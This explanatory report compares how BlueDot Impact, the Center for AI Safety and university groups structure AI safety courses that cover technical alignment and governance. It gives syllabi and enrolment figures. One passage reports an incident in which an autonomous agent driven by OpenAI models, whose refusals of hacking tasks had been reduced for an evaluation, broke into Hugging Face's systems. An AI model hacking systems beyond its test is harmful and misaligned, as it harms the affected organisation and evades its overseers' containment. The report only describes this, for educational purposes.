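Later in 2025, BlueDot Impact announced a larger redesign. It said the trigger was o3, a model OpenAI had announced the previous December. OpenAI had trained o3 to work through problems at length before answering, and the model's results in coding, mathematics and general reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot's staff concluded that AI was advancing faster than they had planned for and that their courses were not comprehensive enough.

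They interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety. They asked how soon AI might pose major risks, how costly it would be to control, how quickly bad actors would get hold of the strongest systems, whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before acting. The experts disagreed about what to do. Some of those most worried about bad actors favoured central government control over the training and use of AI. Some of those who mainly feared a concentration of power instead wanted many developers and a society better able to absorb the damage.

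BlueDot did not pick a side. It adopted "defence in depth", the practice of using several independent safeguards so that others still work when one fails. Nuclear reactors, for example, have both backup cooling and a containment vessel. BlueDot sorted work on AI safety into five layers:

- **Prevent:** stop unsafe developers from training dangerous models, for example through regulation, treaties and controls on computing power.
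- **Detect:** find out what a model can do before it causes harm, by testing it, auditing it or studying its inner workings.
- **Constrain:** keep a model under control even if it has dangerous abilities.
- **Withstand:** prepare society for attacks that use AI, for example with better biosecurity and cybersecurity.
- **Adapt:** help people prosper as AI changes the economy and government.

These layers cut across the old division between alignment and governance. BlueDot wanted treaty negotiators and chip security experts for the first layer, and interpretability researchers and compliance auditors for the second. It thought governance was necessary in all five layers and technical AI safety in at least two.

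BlueDot still divided its courses by occupation. It planned four "parallel tracks": AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Technical AI Safety for machine learning engineers, and Defensive Engineering for people who build resilient infrastructure. Advanced programmes would follow. The only course meant for everyone was the two-hour Future of AI, so a future civil servant could have gone straight from it to AI Governance without taking AGI Strategy.

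The interviews were a reasonable basis for covering more subjects but a weaker one for deciding how to arrange them, because the questions BlueDot listed were all about AI, not teaching.

### From parallel courses to a sequence

By 2026 the arrangement had changed. BlueDot Impact's *Running versions of our courses* (2026) lists four current courses, three of them from the plan. BlueDot said on its homepage in November that most people start with AGI Strategy and then specialise.

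| Course | In the 2025 plan | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | One of four parallel tracks, for leaders and entrepreneurs | The usual starting point, 25 hours |
| Technical AI Safety | Parallel track for machine learning engineers | Specialised course, 30 hours |
| AI Governance, now Frontier AI Governance | Parallel track for policymakers | Specialised course, 40 hours |
| Defensive Engineering | Parallel track for builders | Not among the four courses |
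| Biosecurity | An example of work in the "withstand" layer | Specialised course, 30 hours |

The AGI Strategy course now has a much wider audience. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* lists three groups: experts in fields such as policy or engineering who want to redirect their skills, newcomers who are serious about having a large impact, and people heading for technical or governance roles who "want the strategic picture first". Under the 2025 plan, many people in the last group would have started with a different course.

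The most likely explanation is the problem Jones had described. Specialised courses still needed an introduction, and two hours was probably too short for one. AGI Strategy already included most of what an introduction needed to cover, and it ran every month, so few people had to wait long for it.

Someone who takes AGI Strategy and then Frontier AI Governance spends about 65 hours, compared with roughly 40 in the taught weeks of the old governance course. But they commit to only five or six weeks at a time, or a single intensive week, and can stop after the first course if they lose interest. This structure addresses Jones's worry about long commitments better than his worry about wasted time.

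Projects did become separate, at least for technical students. In a July 2026 summary of its courses, BlueDot Impact listed a 30-hour Technical AI Safety Project Sprint for people who can code, but no equivalent for governance. It recommended taking the Technical AI Safety course first. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project* describes about 25 hours of project work, plus regular one-hour meetings with an expert and around eight other participants.

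### What AGI Strategy covers

AGI Strategy has five units. For each one, students spend about three hours reading and writing, then two hours in a discussion with about eight others. BlueDot Impact had revised the syllabus by September 2026, and the new version mixes technical and governance questions in most units.

The first unit, "The Race to AGI", asks students what future they want and why competing companies and countries find it hard to coordinate. It also has a session on the Hugging Face incident. Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*). A few days later, OpenAI said that its own models had driven the agent and that, for an evaluation, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking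 tasks. The incident suits a mixed cohort because an engineer can ask how to keep an agent inside a test, while a policy adviser can ask whether anyone outside OpenAI should have approved the test.

The second unit gives background for both subjects, covering what drives AI progress, what the systems can do and how progress might accelerate. The third covers three ways AI could cause great harm: loss of control, which is the closest to alignment; authoritarianism, which is mainly a political problem; and biological misuse, which involves both. A company can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but a government may have to decide what happens if another company doesn't.

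The fourth unit, "Strategies for the AGI Transition", moves from the technical challenge to strategies such as "pacing" (controlling how fast AI develops). Students then consider objections and write their own assessment of the situation. In the last unit they choose a focus, study one area more closely and make a plan, which may include a specialised course.

Students therefore choose between technical work and governance after a quick survey of both that takes about 20 hours. In the spring 2026 version, BlueDot Impact allowed 50 minutes for ways to constrain dangerous AI and half an hour each for ways to prevent its training and ways to withstand its effects. In that time, students can learn what people in each field are trying to do, but little about how they do it.

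The third unit of the spring version offered four threats as options: power concentration, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles), catastrophic pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Loss of control was not among them, although BlueDot Impact's *Unit 3* included the essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" in the preceding readings. Loss of control has its own session in the current version, so the revision gave more prominence to the threat that alignment researchers worry about most.

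The fourth unit was called "Defence in Depth" and covered three of the original five layers. By September the layers no longer appeared in the unit's session titles. The new unit seems better suited to a subject experts disagree on, because students compare strategies and examine objections instead of filling in a framework BlueDot has already chosen.

Some repetition also remained. In spring 2026, the session on building defences in BlueDot Impact's Technical AI Safety course had four readings. One, on how a small group could use AI to seize power, was also among the AGI Strategy readings for everyone. Another, a summary of the case for gradual disempowerment, was in one of the AGI Strategy options. BlueDot can't easily remove all of this overlap while it lets people skip AGI Strategy, because those who skip it still need the background.

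### Required or only recommended?

BlueDot Impact's pages are inconsistent about whether applicants to Frontier AI Governance can skip AGI Strategy, the shared course. In an April 2026 post about Frontier AI Governance, BlueDot said that it required AGI Strategy "or some equivalent background". BlueDot had removed that passage by November, but the same post still told AGI Strategy graduates, in effect, that the course was a prerequisite and did not guarantee them a place. According to the course page, *Frontier AI Governance*, applicants do not need to have taken any previous BlueDot course, though some familiarity with AI's capabilities and risks will help.

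BlueDot Impact describes AGI Strategy as "not required, but strongly recommended" for its Technical AI Safety course. Applicants do need to know the basics of how language models learn, which they can get from a two-hour course called AI Foundations.

As of late 2026, AGI Strategy is recommended, but not required, for both courses. The word "prerequisite" is probably left over from the stricter rule. The governance course grew from 25 hours in July to 40 in November, which may partly make up for dropping the requirement, though the course also had ambitious material to fit in. In August, BlueDot Impact was still writing parts of a unit on contested questions, such as who, if anyone, should slow AI development and how to handle powerful models that anyone can download.

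Finishing AGI Strategy doesn't guarantee a place on the governance course either. BlueDot looks for applicants who have already started writing, building or working on something in the field. It warns graduates that they may need more time if their main plan is to take another course.

AGI Strategy is also selective. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, BlueDot Impact tells people who have not yet thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI to take Future of AI first. That short course is open to anyone, so it partly serves the purpose Jones intended for the shared introduction. But he wanted everyone to have five full sessions before BlueDot selected anybody, and BlueDot now makes its first selection after two hours.

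### Teaching the shared material in person

BlueDot has also tried teaching mixed groups in person. BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* describes an early trial, somewhere between an intensive course and a start-up incubator, in which seven people spent five days in BlueDot's office. They studied threats and possible responses, then wrote six proposals on subjects including data centre security, hidden safeguards in models and simulations of AI crises. BlueDot aimed to find at least one pair of co-founders, and a week later it still didn't know whether it had.

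Context Week was closer to AGI Strategy. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* describes how 24 people, some new to AI safety and some already working in it, met in Berkeley, California, from 31 August to 3 September 2026. They read primary sources, compared strategies for responding to advanced AI, and argued for assigned positions in debates. They also discussed organisations in the field, drafted memos about their career options, and got feedback from facilitators and one another.

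Four days together allow much more conversation than five two-hour video calls, but a residential programme for 24 people is hard to offer to thousands. BlueDot has ended the experiment. People can still express interest through the application form, though they may not get a reply.

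## How did the Center for AI Safety move from a technical course to a combined one?

The Center for AI Safety kept its technical course and wrote a second, broader one. Introduction to ML Safety, which first ran online from September to November 2022, was for people who already knew machine learning (ML). AI Safety, Ethics, and Society followed in 2024. It assumes no technical knowledge and teaches all its students technical safety, ethics and governance, without dividing them into tracks. BlueDot, by contrast, now recommends a shared course before its specialised ones. The center lists the broader course among its active projects and the technical one among its resources for students.

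### A course for people who knew machine learning

The centre tried out the material in summer 2022 on ML Safety Scholars, a programme mostly for undergraduates. The nine-week programme took 30 to 40 hours a week and paid students $4,500. Woodside's *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* reports that more than 450 people applied, just over 100 got places, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. Many students had assumed the stated hours were exaggerated.

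The programme also taught machine learning, including deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks and underlies most current AI. Students found this so hard that they spent about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three. Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and only one thought it less important. Dropouts did not take the survey, and they might have been less enthusiastic.

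Introduction to ML Safety was a shorter version that made deep learning a prerequisite instead of teaching it. Applicants also needed multivariable calculus, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics. The Center for AI Safety asked for at least five hours a week for eight weeks: about an hour of recorded lectures, one to two hours of reading, one to two hours of written assignments and an hour of discussion. People who finished and were eligible to work in the United States could receive $1,000, or about $25 an hour.

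The Center for AI Safety called Ngo's curriculum the best resource for a conceptual overview, but its *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* gave three reasons for writing another. No existing course covered empirical safety research, meaning experiments on real machine learning systems. None was structured like a university course, with lectures and assignments, so that a professor could easily adopt it. And most existing material assumed that readers were unusually open to the idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival, which the centre did not want to assume of machine learning researchers.

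The course had two tracks, but both taught technical safety. The introductory track was for people new to AI safety and covered the arguments about existential risk alongside the research. The advanced track was for people who already understood those arguments and wanted to start contributing. Both tracks required the same background in mathematics and deep learning, so a lawyer without it could not join either.

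The centre announced the first round only 13 days before it began. A reader complained that this gave facilitators five days to apply and participants eight, that many of the course notes seemed incomplete, and that the course looked rushed or amateurish. The organisers apologised for the deadlines and offered extensions. They explained that unforeseen events had made them responsible for the round only a couple of weeks earlier, and that they preferred a quick and possibly smaller start to cancelling. They also said that the lectures, readings and homework were essentially ready and that the notes were optional. Applications for the spring 2023 round closed three weeks before the start, compared with five days for the first round.

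### Robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety

The course borrowed safety engineering's view of risk as the product of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability to it. If the hazard is a wet floor, the risk of injury also depends on how many people walk across it and how easily they break a bone. Mopping the floor, sending people another way or giving them better shoes would each reduce the risk.

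Three of the four main units each addressed one part of that product, and the fourth addressed the surroundings:

- **Robustness** reduces vulnerability. Students learned to fool models with slightly altered inputs and to train models that are harder to fool.
- **Monitoring** reduces exposure by finding hazards before they grow. Students learned to detect unusual inputs, for example, and to look for "Trojans", harmful behaviours that an attacker hides in a model and that appear only in response to a particular trigger.
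- **Alignment** reduces hazards that come from the model itself because it pursues the wrong goals. The unit covered honesty and machine ethics, which includes teaching models about moral theories.
- **Systemic safety** uses AI to make the world better able to cope with AI. Its three lectures covered better decisions by institutions, defence against cyberattacks and cooperation between AI systems.

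The course covered societal questions mainly under systemic safety, where it treated them as problems for machine learning to solve. In the lecture on decision-making, students learned how AI could improve forecasts, which might help a government choose a policy, but they did not study how governments make policy. The organisers had left out research areas that did not yet involve machine learning experiments, so there was little room for law or diplomacy. The final unit, on existential risk, mentioned weapons and "value lock-in" (one set of values becoming permanent), but again had no session on the institutions that might prevent either.

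The unit also offered little practice. The centre's announcement describes homework for every other part of the course, including programming exercises on robustness, monitoring and alignment, but none for systemic safety.

An oil and gas engineer who had worked through the lectures found this part of the course the hardest to connect to the rest. The engineer's review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, praises the use of real safety engineering but calls the four units "rather fuzzy". The engineer questions what better forecasting or cyberdefence has to do with aligning AI, and doubts that AI would be better than economists at solving cooperation problems. Woodside, who had helped create the course, replied that a responsible company's model could still cause a catastrophe if someone stole it and used it irresponsibly.

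That is a good reason to teach cyberdefence. But the reason depends on how companies, thieves and states behave, which the course hardly covered, so the engineer's confusion is understandable. The review is limited evidence because its author had no work experience in machine learning, only browsed the review questions, and saw a version of the course with several lectures still missing.

### How much did it overlap with AI Safety Fundamentals?

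In 2023 the organisers told applicants that their course "does not overlap much" with AGI Safety Fundamentals. The Center for AI Safety's *Skill up in ML for AI safety* (2023) explained that the new course focused on empirical research rather than conceptual work, and that homework would test whether students understood the technical material. The Center repeated the claim for the summer round.

Someone who had helped design the course gave more detail in a reply to a reader. They wrote that AGI Safety Fundamentals was best for learning about many conceptual research directions, while Introduction to ML Safety was better for learning to read papers and understand the latest research. They suggested that people who mainly wanted engineering skills consider MLAB, a programming course. They also noted that they had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals a long time ago.

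The claim seems right about students' weekly work, since Ngo's course involved no programming and far less mathematics. The centre accepted AGI Safety Fundamentals as enough safety background for facilitators, but warned them that they would have to learn much of the material before each session. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 29% of that programme's graduates had already completed AGI Safety Fundamentals or a similar reading group, so some people evidently wanted both.

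The two courses overlapped more in their ideas, since both covered systems that exploit badly chosen objectives, deception, and ways of seeing inside a model. When the centre published its materials, a commenter named Richard, presumably Ngo, suggested adding a paper on goal misgeneralisation, and the organisers did so. Neither course taught much governance, so a student who took both would have learned far more about AI systems than about how to regulate them.

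### A textbook for everyone else

By the end of 2023 the centre was preparing a textbook that drew on economics and philosophy as well as engineering. It released the book online in 2024 with an accompanying course, and Taylor & Francis published the print edition that December. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) describes the intended audience as students and professionals who want to understand the main problems in AI safety, especially those wondering how to contribute. The first round of the course offered nine weeks of small-group discussion and then a four-week project, again at about five hours a week.

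Most of the technical course is recognisable in the chapter list of the Center for AI Safety's book, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, but the proportions are very different.

| Introduction to ML Safety | AI Safety, Ethics, and Society |
|---|---|
| Review of deep learning for people who had studied it | A non-mathematical chapter on AI fundamentals |
| Unit on hazard analysis | Chapters on safety engineering and complex systems |
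| Units on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety | Four sections of one chapter, "Single Agent Safety" |
| One lecture on machine ethics | A chapter on beneficial AI and machine ethics |
| One lecture on cooperative AI | A chapter on collective action problems |
| Closing unit on existential risk | Opening chapter on catastrophic risks |
| No unit on law or policy | A chapter on governance |

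The four units that had made up most of the technical course now share one of the book's eight chapters. Systemic safety is an odd fit among them because it concerns the setting around an AI system more than any single system, but the book also covers that setting at length elsewhere.

The ethics chapter is about which goals an AI system should have, a question that remains even if engineers can give it any goal. The chapter has separate sections on preferences, happiness and wellbeing, because an AI that gives a gambler what he wants may not make him happy or improve his life. The chapter on collective action uses game theory to explain how companies or armies can end up in a race that none of them wanted. The governance chapter covers rules within companies, national regulation, international agreements, control of computing power, and how widely available powerful AI should be.

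The book opens with four kinds of catastrophic risk and loosely matches each to a later chapter: malicious use to governance, races to collective action, accidents caused by badly run organisations to safety engineering, and rogue AIs to the chapter on single systems. Alignment is central to only one of the four, so on this view a course that taught only alignment would leave out most of the problem.

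One main reason the Center for AI Safety gave for its course being different was that understanding AI risk takes knowledge from several disciplines, which nobody had yet combined in one text. In *AISN #45* (2024), a review of its year, the centre called the book the first comprehensive AI safety textbook accessible to people outside machine learning.

The other was the book's reliance on "time-tested" theories, such as game theory and the study of complex systems, which the organisers hoped would remain useful as AI changed. This is a sensible choice for a printed book, because the basics of game theory will be the same in ten years, whereas BlueDot's staff had to keep replacing readings. However, students spend time on general theory that they could have spent on current models or laws.

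### Political scientists and a shorter version

A course without technical prerequisites let the centre recruit from other professions. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (May 2025), Edson, who worked at the centre, invited members of a political science mailing list to join the summer round and take the same course as everyone else. Edson argued that economic and military uses of AI could upset the balance of power between countries, and that specialists in politics and international relations could help shape global norms.

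Edson sent almost the same message in October for the round that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. This time, readers had a week to apply, less than the eight days that had annoyed someone in 2022, though the centre may have advertised earlier elsewhere. Neither message indicates how many political scientists had joined.

A free, abridged and updated version is also available on the online learning platform Coursera. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, Hendrycks (2024) describes its three modules: what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and strategies for governing it. Governance has one of the three modules, compared with one of the textbook's eight chapters, while technical safety no longer has its own. The module on risks may cover some technical safety, but someone who took only this version would probably learn more about what governments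 could do than what engineers could do. Hendrycks gives no enrolment figure or rating for this version.

### Enrolment, completion and adoption

The published figures for the two courses are sparse, and all of them come from the centre:

- **Autumn 2022:** the centre's reviews of 2023 and 2024 give no figure for the first round of Introduction to ML Safety.
- **2023:** two further rounds reached about 100 people in total, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023).
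- **2024:** the first round of AI Safety, Ethics, and Society had 240 participants.
- **By June 2025:** the combined course had taught more than 500 students, according to Smith (2025), in *AI Safety & Society Textbook*, a message to academics from the centre's programme manager.

The combined course's first round had more than twice as many people as the two technical rounds of 2023 together, and at least 260 more joined over roughly the next eight months. Far more people are eligible for a course without prerequisites. The centre had also become better known by then, and its newsletter tripled its readership in 2024, to more than 24,000 subscribers. The larger enrolment therefore does not mean that people preferred governance to technical work.

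The centre's yearly reviews include no completion rates or student ratings for either course. The only completion figure from its early teaching is for ML Safety Scholars, where about 60% graduated, and this is weak evidence about a course that takes five hours a week. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, praised the textbook for covering both technical challenges and coordination between people, but he was not a student on the course. One reader of the 2024 review thanked the centre for a course that had "helped me grow my understanding of the field".

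Those reviews do not list universities that have adopted either course, although the centre wanted universities to do so from the beginning. It designed Introduction to ML Safety for professors to teach, and in 2025 Smith was offering lecture slides for the textbook. Other organisers used the centre's material. BlueDot included an excerpt on rogue AIs in its governance readings, and a group in Groningen, in the Netherlands, adopted the whole combined course.

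### What happened to coding and research practice?

The combined course dropped required coding, which was probably a real loss for future engineers. In ML Safety Scholars, graduates found the programming assignments difficult but overwhelmingly useful, and Woodside argued that people can think they understand a method until they try to implement it. Students can learn why a model might fail by reading about adversarial attacks, but programming one also teaches them how easily it fails and which defences don't work.

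But the technical course had less coding than its prerequisites suggest. A later version asked students to complete two of four coding assignments, one of which was a review of deep learning. Two assignments in eight weeks are useful practice for someone who can already program, but far too little to train a researcher.

The combined course preserved research practice better because it added a project. Participants had about 20 hours for it, at five hours a week for four weeks, while the written assignments in Introduction to ML Safety took 8 to 16 hours in total. The centre suggested a short piece of research as one option for the project. Participants therefore had more time to work on their own question, but less training in how to answer technical ones.

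The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* lists both technical and governance projects among the 2025 prizewinners. The technical projects include work on detecting attacks against groups of AI agents and on how a training method holds up under attack. The governance projects include work on China's computing power and on protecting insiders who want to make AI safer. The centre chose which projects to display. The people who did the technical projects had probably learned machine learning elsewhere, so their success is evidence that the course gave skilled people room to do research, but it doesn't show that the course taught them how to do it.

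The change had almost no downside for political scientists, since the technical course would not have admitted most of them. Machine learning students who wanted to do research lost the weekly exercises and would have to work through the older materials, which the center still publishes, on their own.

AISIG, a group in Groningen, taught AI Safety Fundamentals to more than 40 students over two years. Its *Courses* explains that the group switched to the combined course in 2024–25 because of its broader scope. It then divided the students into technical and governance cohorts, since most had either a technical or a legal background. Both cohorts covered some of each subject, but the technical one had extra sessions on topics such as adversarial attacks and interpretability, and the governance one spent more time on real cases.

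## How do university and local groups divide the material?

Groningen teaches two versions of one curriculum, which seems to be unusual. Several of the larger American groups teach policy in a separate course. Oxford and Cambridge have started everyone together and divided them later, and MIT teaches one course that includes a little policy.

### Harvard and Georgia Tech added policy courses

The Harvard AI Safety Team began in spring 2022 with purely technical aims, announcing that it wanted to encourage undergraduates to pursue careers in technical AI safety. It added governance on a small scale that autumn. Together with MIT AI Alignment, it enrolled about 130 people in 13 introductory alignment groups and 15 people in two governance groups. The following February, the two organizations expanded their governance work with a three-day workshop in Washington. *Apply to HAIST/MAIA's AI Governance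 Workshop in DC (Feb 17-20)* advertised it as a mix of policy readings, meetings with professionals and a simulated AI crisis.

The Harvard group, now called the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), has taught the two subjects separately. In summer 2024 it offered one eight-week reading group on technical safety and another on policy (AI Safety Student Team, *2024 Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowship and Socials in Boston*, 2024). It calls these "fellowships", the usual student term for selective reading groups. Both were still running in spring 2026, at two hours a week with no homework.

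Applicants to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* should already know the basics of machine learning, and the group warns them that the fellowship does not cover the governance implications of technical problems. The policy fellowship does not require machine learning knowledge, and its past members have studied law, public policy and political science as well as technical subjects. Students can do both, which would take about 32 hours in total.

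AISST's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* has become more political. In spring 2025, two of its four listed questions were how regulators could audit AI systems and how special hardware could stop irresponsible people from building powerful ones. A year later, AISST had replaced those two with questions about legal liability, rivalry with China, export controls and whether to pause AI development. BlueDot's governance course had moved in the same direction.

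Georgia Tech made the change later. In 2024–25 its only introductory course was a six-week technical one "distilled from BlueDot Impact's course", according to Yixiong and Parv in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*. Governance work began as a side project, in which about a dozen members spent three weeks responding to the US government's request for public comments on its AI plans. The project was the group's first to directly involve public policy students and faculty, and the team became a governance working group.

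By autumn 2025, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative had a separate policy fellowship. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* gives figures for each course, which few other organisers do.

| Course | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Technical, autumn 2025 | 150 | about 58 |
| Policy, autumn 2025 | 94 | about 22 |
| Technical, spring 2026 | 88 | 68 |
| Policy, spring 2026 | 27 | 21 |

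The organisers say they missed several great applicants in the autumn because they lacked capacity. The shortage affected policy applicants more. They accepted 23% of policy applicants and 39% of technical ones. In spring they accepted a little over three-quarters of each group.

Policy students were also much more likely to stay. By the organisers' rough estimate, policy cohorts ended at 85% of their starting size and technical ones at 50%. The gap was similar at Harvard and MIT in 2022, where 14 of the 15 governance participants were still attending at the end of the semester, compared with about 60 of the 130 in the alignment groups.

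It isn't clear why. A reader of the 2022 figures guessed that most of the 15 were already interested in AI governance, and so were unlike the people a larger programme would attract. Technical readings may also be harder to keep up with, and many Georgia Tech students stopped doing them. Neither group had a combined course for comparison, so the figures don't show that separating the subjects kept anyone from leaving. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative found that discussions worked best with five or six people, so to allow for dropout it now suggests starting technical cohorts with 10 to 12 people and policy cohorts with six to eight.

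It is also changing its curriculum to spend more time on strategy and the case for AI safety, and less on technical papers. The organisers had noticed that audiences struggled with talks about the speaker's own technical research.

### Policy courses and bootcamps

Some organisers teach policy without a matching technical course. AI Safety Türkiye ran a five-week programme called Introduction to AI Governance, which received nearly twice as many applications as it had places. In an undated account, *First Introduction Session*, the group says it modelled the programme on BlueDot's course of the same name but tried to make it more focused and up to date. A visiting governance researcher joined for one week. Some participants later won places on BlueDot's own courses.

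A student who had completed BlueDot's governance course founded a policy-only group at George Washington University in January 2026. The founder explains in *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* that many students there already wanted government careers but knew little about AI. The group held open workshops and talks, and ran a weekly writing fellowship in which each member worked on a policy memo, rather than copying BlueDot's course. It was part of an existing foreign policy society, which had members, funding and permission to put up posters. Few technical groups could find a host like that, and a policy group at a technical university might also struggle to find one.

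Most of these courses are for beginners, but ENAIS, a European network for AI safety groups, and AIS Hungary, a group in that region, created Deep Dive, a nine-week intermediate course for people who had already completed an introduction to AI policy. It compares regulation in different countries, looks at lessons from the governance of other technologies, and ends with a project. It also covers technical alignment, as one of several complications that policymakers face. More than 80 people expressed interest before applications opened. When a reader asked which introductory course to take first, another reader mentioned that AIS Collab, a separate organisation, was starting one that summer based on BlueDot's policy curriculum.

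ML4Good runs free, residential bootcamps in both subjects, each lasting eight days and taking about 20 people. For autumn 2026, ML4Good (2026) scheduled two technical camps, one in Britain and one in France, and two governance and strategy camps, both in France. The technical camps are for people with some technical background. The governance and strategy camps partly serve as a general non-technical track, for a much wider group that includes people who want to work in operations, media or field-building (recruiting and supporting other people in AI safety).

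The bootcamps look for people who have taken a first step, such as a BlueDot or university course, so many of their participants should have some idea which subject they prefer. This makes separate camps easier to justify than separate courses for complete beginners.

### Oxford and Cambridge divided students later

In early 2025 the student groups at Oxford and Cambridge both ran programmes that began with shared sessions and then let people specialise. BlueDot had tried a similar sequence a few weeks before, but neither group gives that as the reason for its programme's structure.

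OAISI (2025) described the Oxford course that replaced the Strategy Fellowship of autumn 2024, which had similar aims. The new course lasted six weeks at two hours a week, with all the reading done in the sessions. Everyone spent the first three weeks on the risks of advanced AI and the strategic questions they raise. Participants then joined a technical or governance cohort, depending on their background and interests, to study ways of reducing the risks.

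Governance and technical students share only six hours of material, compared with the 25 hours of BlueDot's AGI Strategy course, but both groups hear the same case for concern. Facilitators could choose to lead only one half, so a policy specialist could take a governance cohort without teaching the introduction, which may have made recruitment easier.

The Cambridge programme was more flexible. CAISH's *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track* describes a six-week programme that took three to five hours a week and began with one to three introductory workshops. Participants then had to attend at least four more, chosen from a list that ranged from Python programming to policy. They could follow a technical track, a governance and policy track, or a mix of the two. The group could offer this partly because it ran single workshops with visiting experts instead of weekly cohorts. The drawback is that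 the experts running later workshops can't assume much knowledge from earlier ones.

To enter the second stage, Oxford fellows had to be accepted again for the last three weeks, and Cambridge participants had to complete the introductory assignments satisfactorily. Adam Jones had wanted something similar at BlueDot. For a small group with few specialist facilitators, a shared opening is an easy way to find out which participants are serious.

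Oxford's OAISI also considered widening its research bootcamp. In *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026), the group said it might run a generalist stream that summer alongside the usual two-week technical one. It later dropped the generalist stream, but said it might offer one in future.

### Combined courses are mostly technical

MIT had shared in the separate governance groups of 2022, but by spring 2026 its introductory course combined the two subjects. MIT AI Alignment lists a self-paced introduction to machine learning and then eight topics:

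- the direction of AI progress
- outer alignment
- inner alignment
- threat models
- control and scalable oversight
- interpretability and evaluations
- governance and liability
- research and careers

Governance is one of eight topics. It covers liability law, control of computing power, US export controls on China and other regulatory tools, which is a lot for one meeting. The topic on threat models includes bioterrorism and cyberwarfare, so students also learn about some of the problems that worry policymakers. BlueDot's 2024 alignment course also had one governance session out of eight, but nobody called it a combined course, so the difference is mainly in what the organisers say each course is for.

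MIT students who want to study more policy have an unusual advantage because Harvard's separate policy fellowship is nearby and has admitted MIT doctoral students. A group without such a neighbour would have to teach the extra policy material itself.

AI Safety USC, at the University of Southern California, also designed one fellowship for students interested in alignment and governance, and expected them to have backgrounds ranging from mathematics to law. Early on, in late 2022, one of its founders had asked the Harvard and MIT organisers whether a governance track was worth the effort, since all of the group's members were stronger in technical subjects than in philosophy, politics or economics. A combined course lets a group like this include some governance without having to find enough policy students to fill a cohort.

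### A Harvard class for credit

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works part-time at OpenAI, taught a graduate class on AI safety in autumn 2025. It was much more demanding than a student reading group. Students needed to be comfortable with proofs, probability and Python, and had to reproduce part of a published experiment on misalignment before they could enrol. The head teaching assistant reports in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that 274 people filled in an interest form. Harvard's evaluation puts the final class size at 65.

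In the July announcement, Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak promised to focus on technical questions. Of the 19 questions he thought the class might consider, one was about individual freedom, one was about war, and none was directly about regulation.

The class he taught was broader. At least four of the 13 sessions in Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) were mainly about society or policy:

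- **2 October:** companies' content policies and how they enforce them
- **30 October:** effects on jobs, productivity and inequality
- **13 November:** emotional reliance on AI and persuasion, with regulation, standards and audits listed under the same date
- **20 November:** autonomous weapons and mass surveillance

Barak called his AI safety course a "tasting menu" course. In Barak (2025), *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he worried that students might learn less when the lectures became too philosophical, but he wasn't sure he wanted to narrow the range. The assignments reduced this risk somewhat. Students heard about economics and war in lectures, but their main projects were to reproduce AI safety experiments or do new research. The course therefore combined alignment and governance far more in its lectures than in its graded work.

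Harvard (2025) received evaluation forms from 44 of the 65 students. Only 35 rated the course overall, giving it a mean of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. The form had no separate question about the policy sessions.

The comments are more useful. Several students wanted more technical depth, and one wrote that the lectures sometimes felt very speculative, "especially those on societal impacts". Another found the economists and the lecturer on content policy particularly eye-opening. One student, who came in interested in algorithmic bias and privacy, said the course clarified how technical research relates to social and policy concerns. Some of the 21 students who answered the head teaching assistant's own survey also asked for more technical material.

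Barak had selected these students partly by how well they did on a coding exercise, so it's unsurprising that some wanted more technical work. Their comments are weak evidence of how law students would have reacted. The complaints about the societal lectures also have a more specific explanation. One student objected that the course treated the industry's work "as gospel" and left too little time to argue with it. The guest lecturers on content policy and economics both worked for OpenAI. Barak had disclosed his own position there, and guests from several other organisations gave technical lectures, but students might have preferred a session on regulation with a critic of the companies.

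Stanford teaches alignment and governance in separate classes. Max Lamparth teaches Introduction to AI Governance in the winter quarter, and the university describes it as open to students from all backgrounds. Students study governance within organisations, in national law and between countries, and assess whether the technical measures that rules depend on are feasible. The autumn 2025 schedule for the AI safety class starts with topics such as reward functions, human preferences and training data (Stanford, 2025). A university can offer two classes without much trouble because it pays lecturers and its students expect to choose from a catalogue, whereas a student society has to find volunteers for both.

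### Why groups copy BlueDot's curricula

In an account of its work in 2023, BlueDot Impact estimated that more than 100 local groups worldwide were using its curricula, without BlueDot "actively encouraging this". It did not explain how it made the estimate or say how many groups used the alignment curriculum and how many used the governance one.

Groups have changed the length and format more than the content. In 2022 the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment moved the reading into longer meetings and added three weeks. If a reading did not work for the first cohorts each week, they replaced it for later cohorts. Students liked the interpretability material most, but it came in weeks seven and eight, after many had left, so the organisers planned to cover technical topics earlier.

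Other groups made fewer changes. In summer 2023, EA NYUAD (2023), a group at New York University Abu Dhabi, ran a seven-week programme with one-hour discussions. Its facilitators were members who knew something about alignment but weren't necessarily researchers, whereas all but one of the facilitators at Harvard and MIT had done research on their group's topic. A ready-made curriculum matters more to a group like EA NYUAD, whose facilitators may not be able to judge which papers are worth reading.

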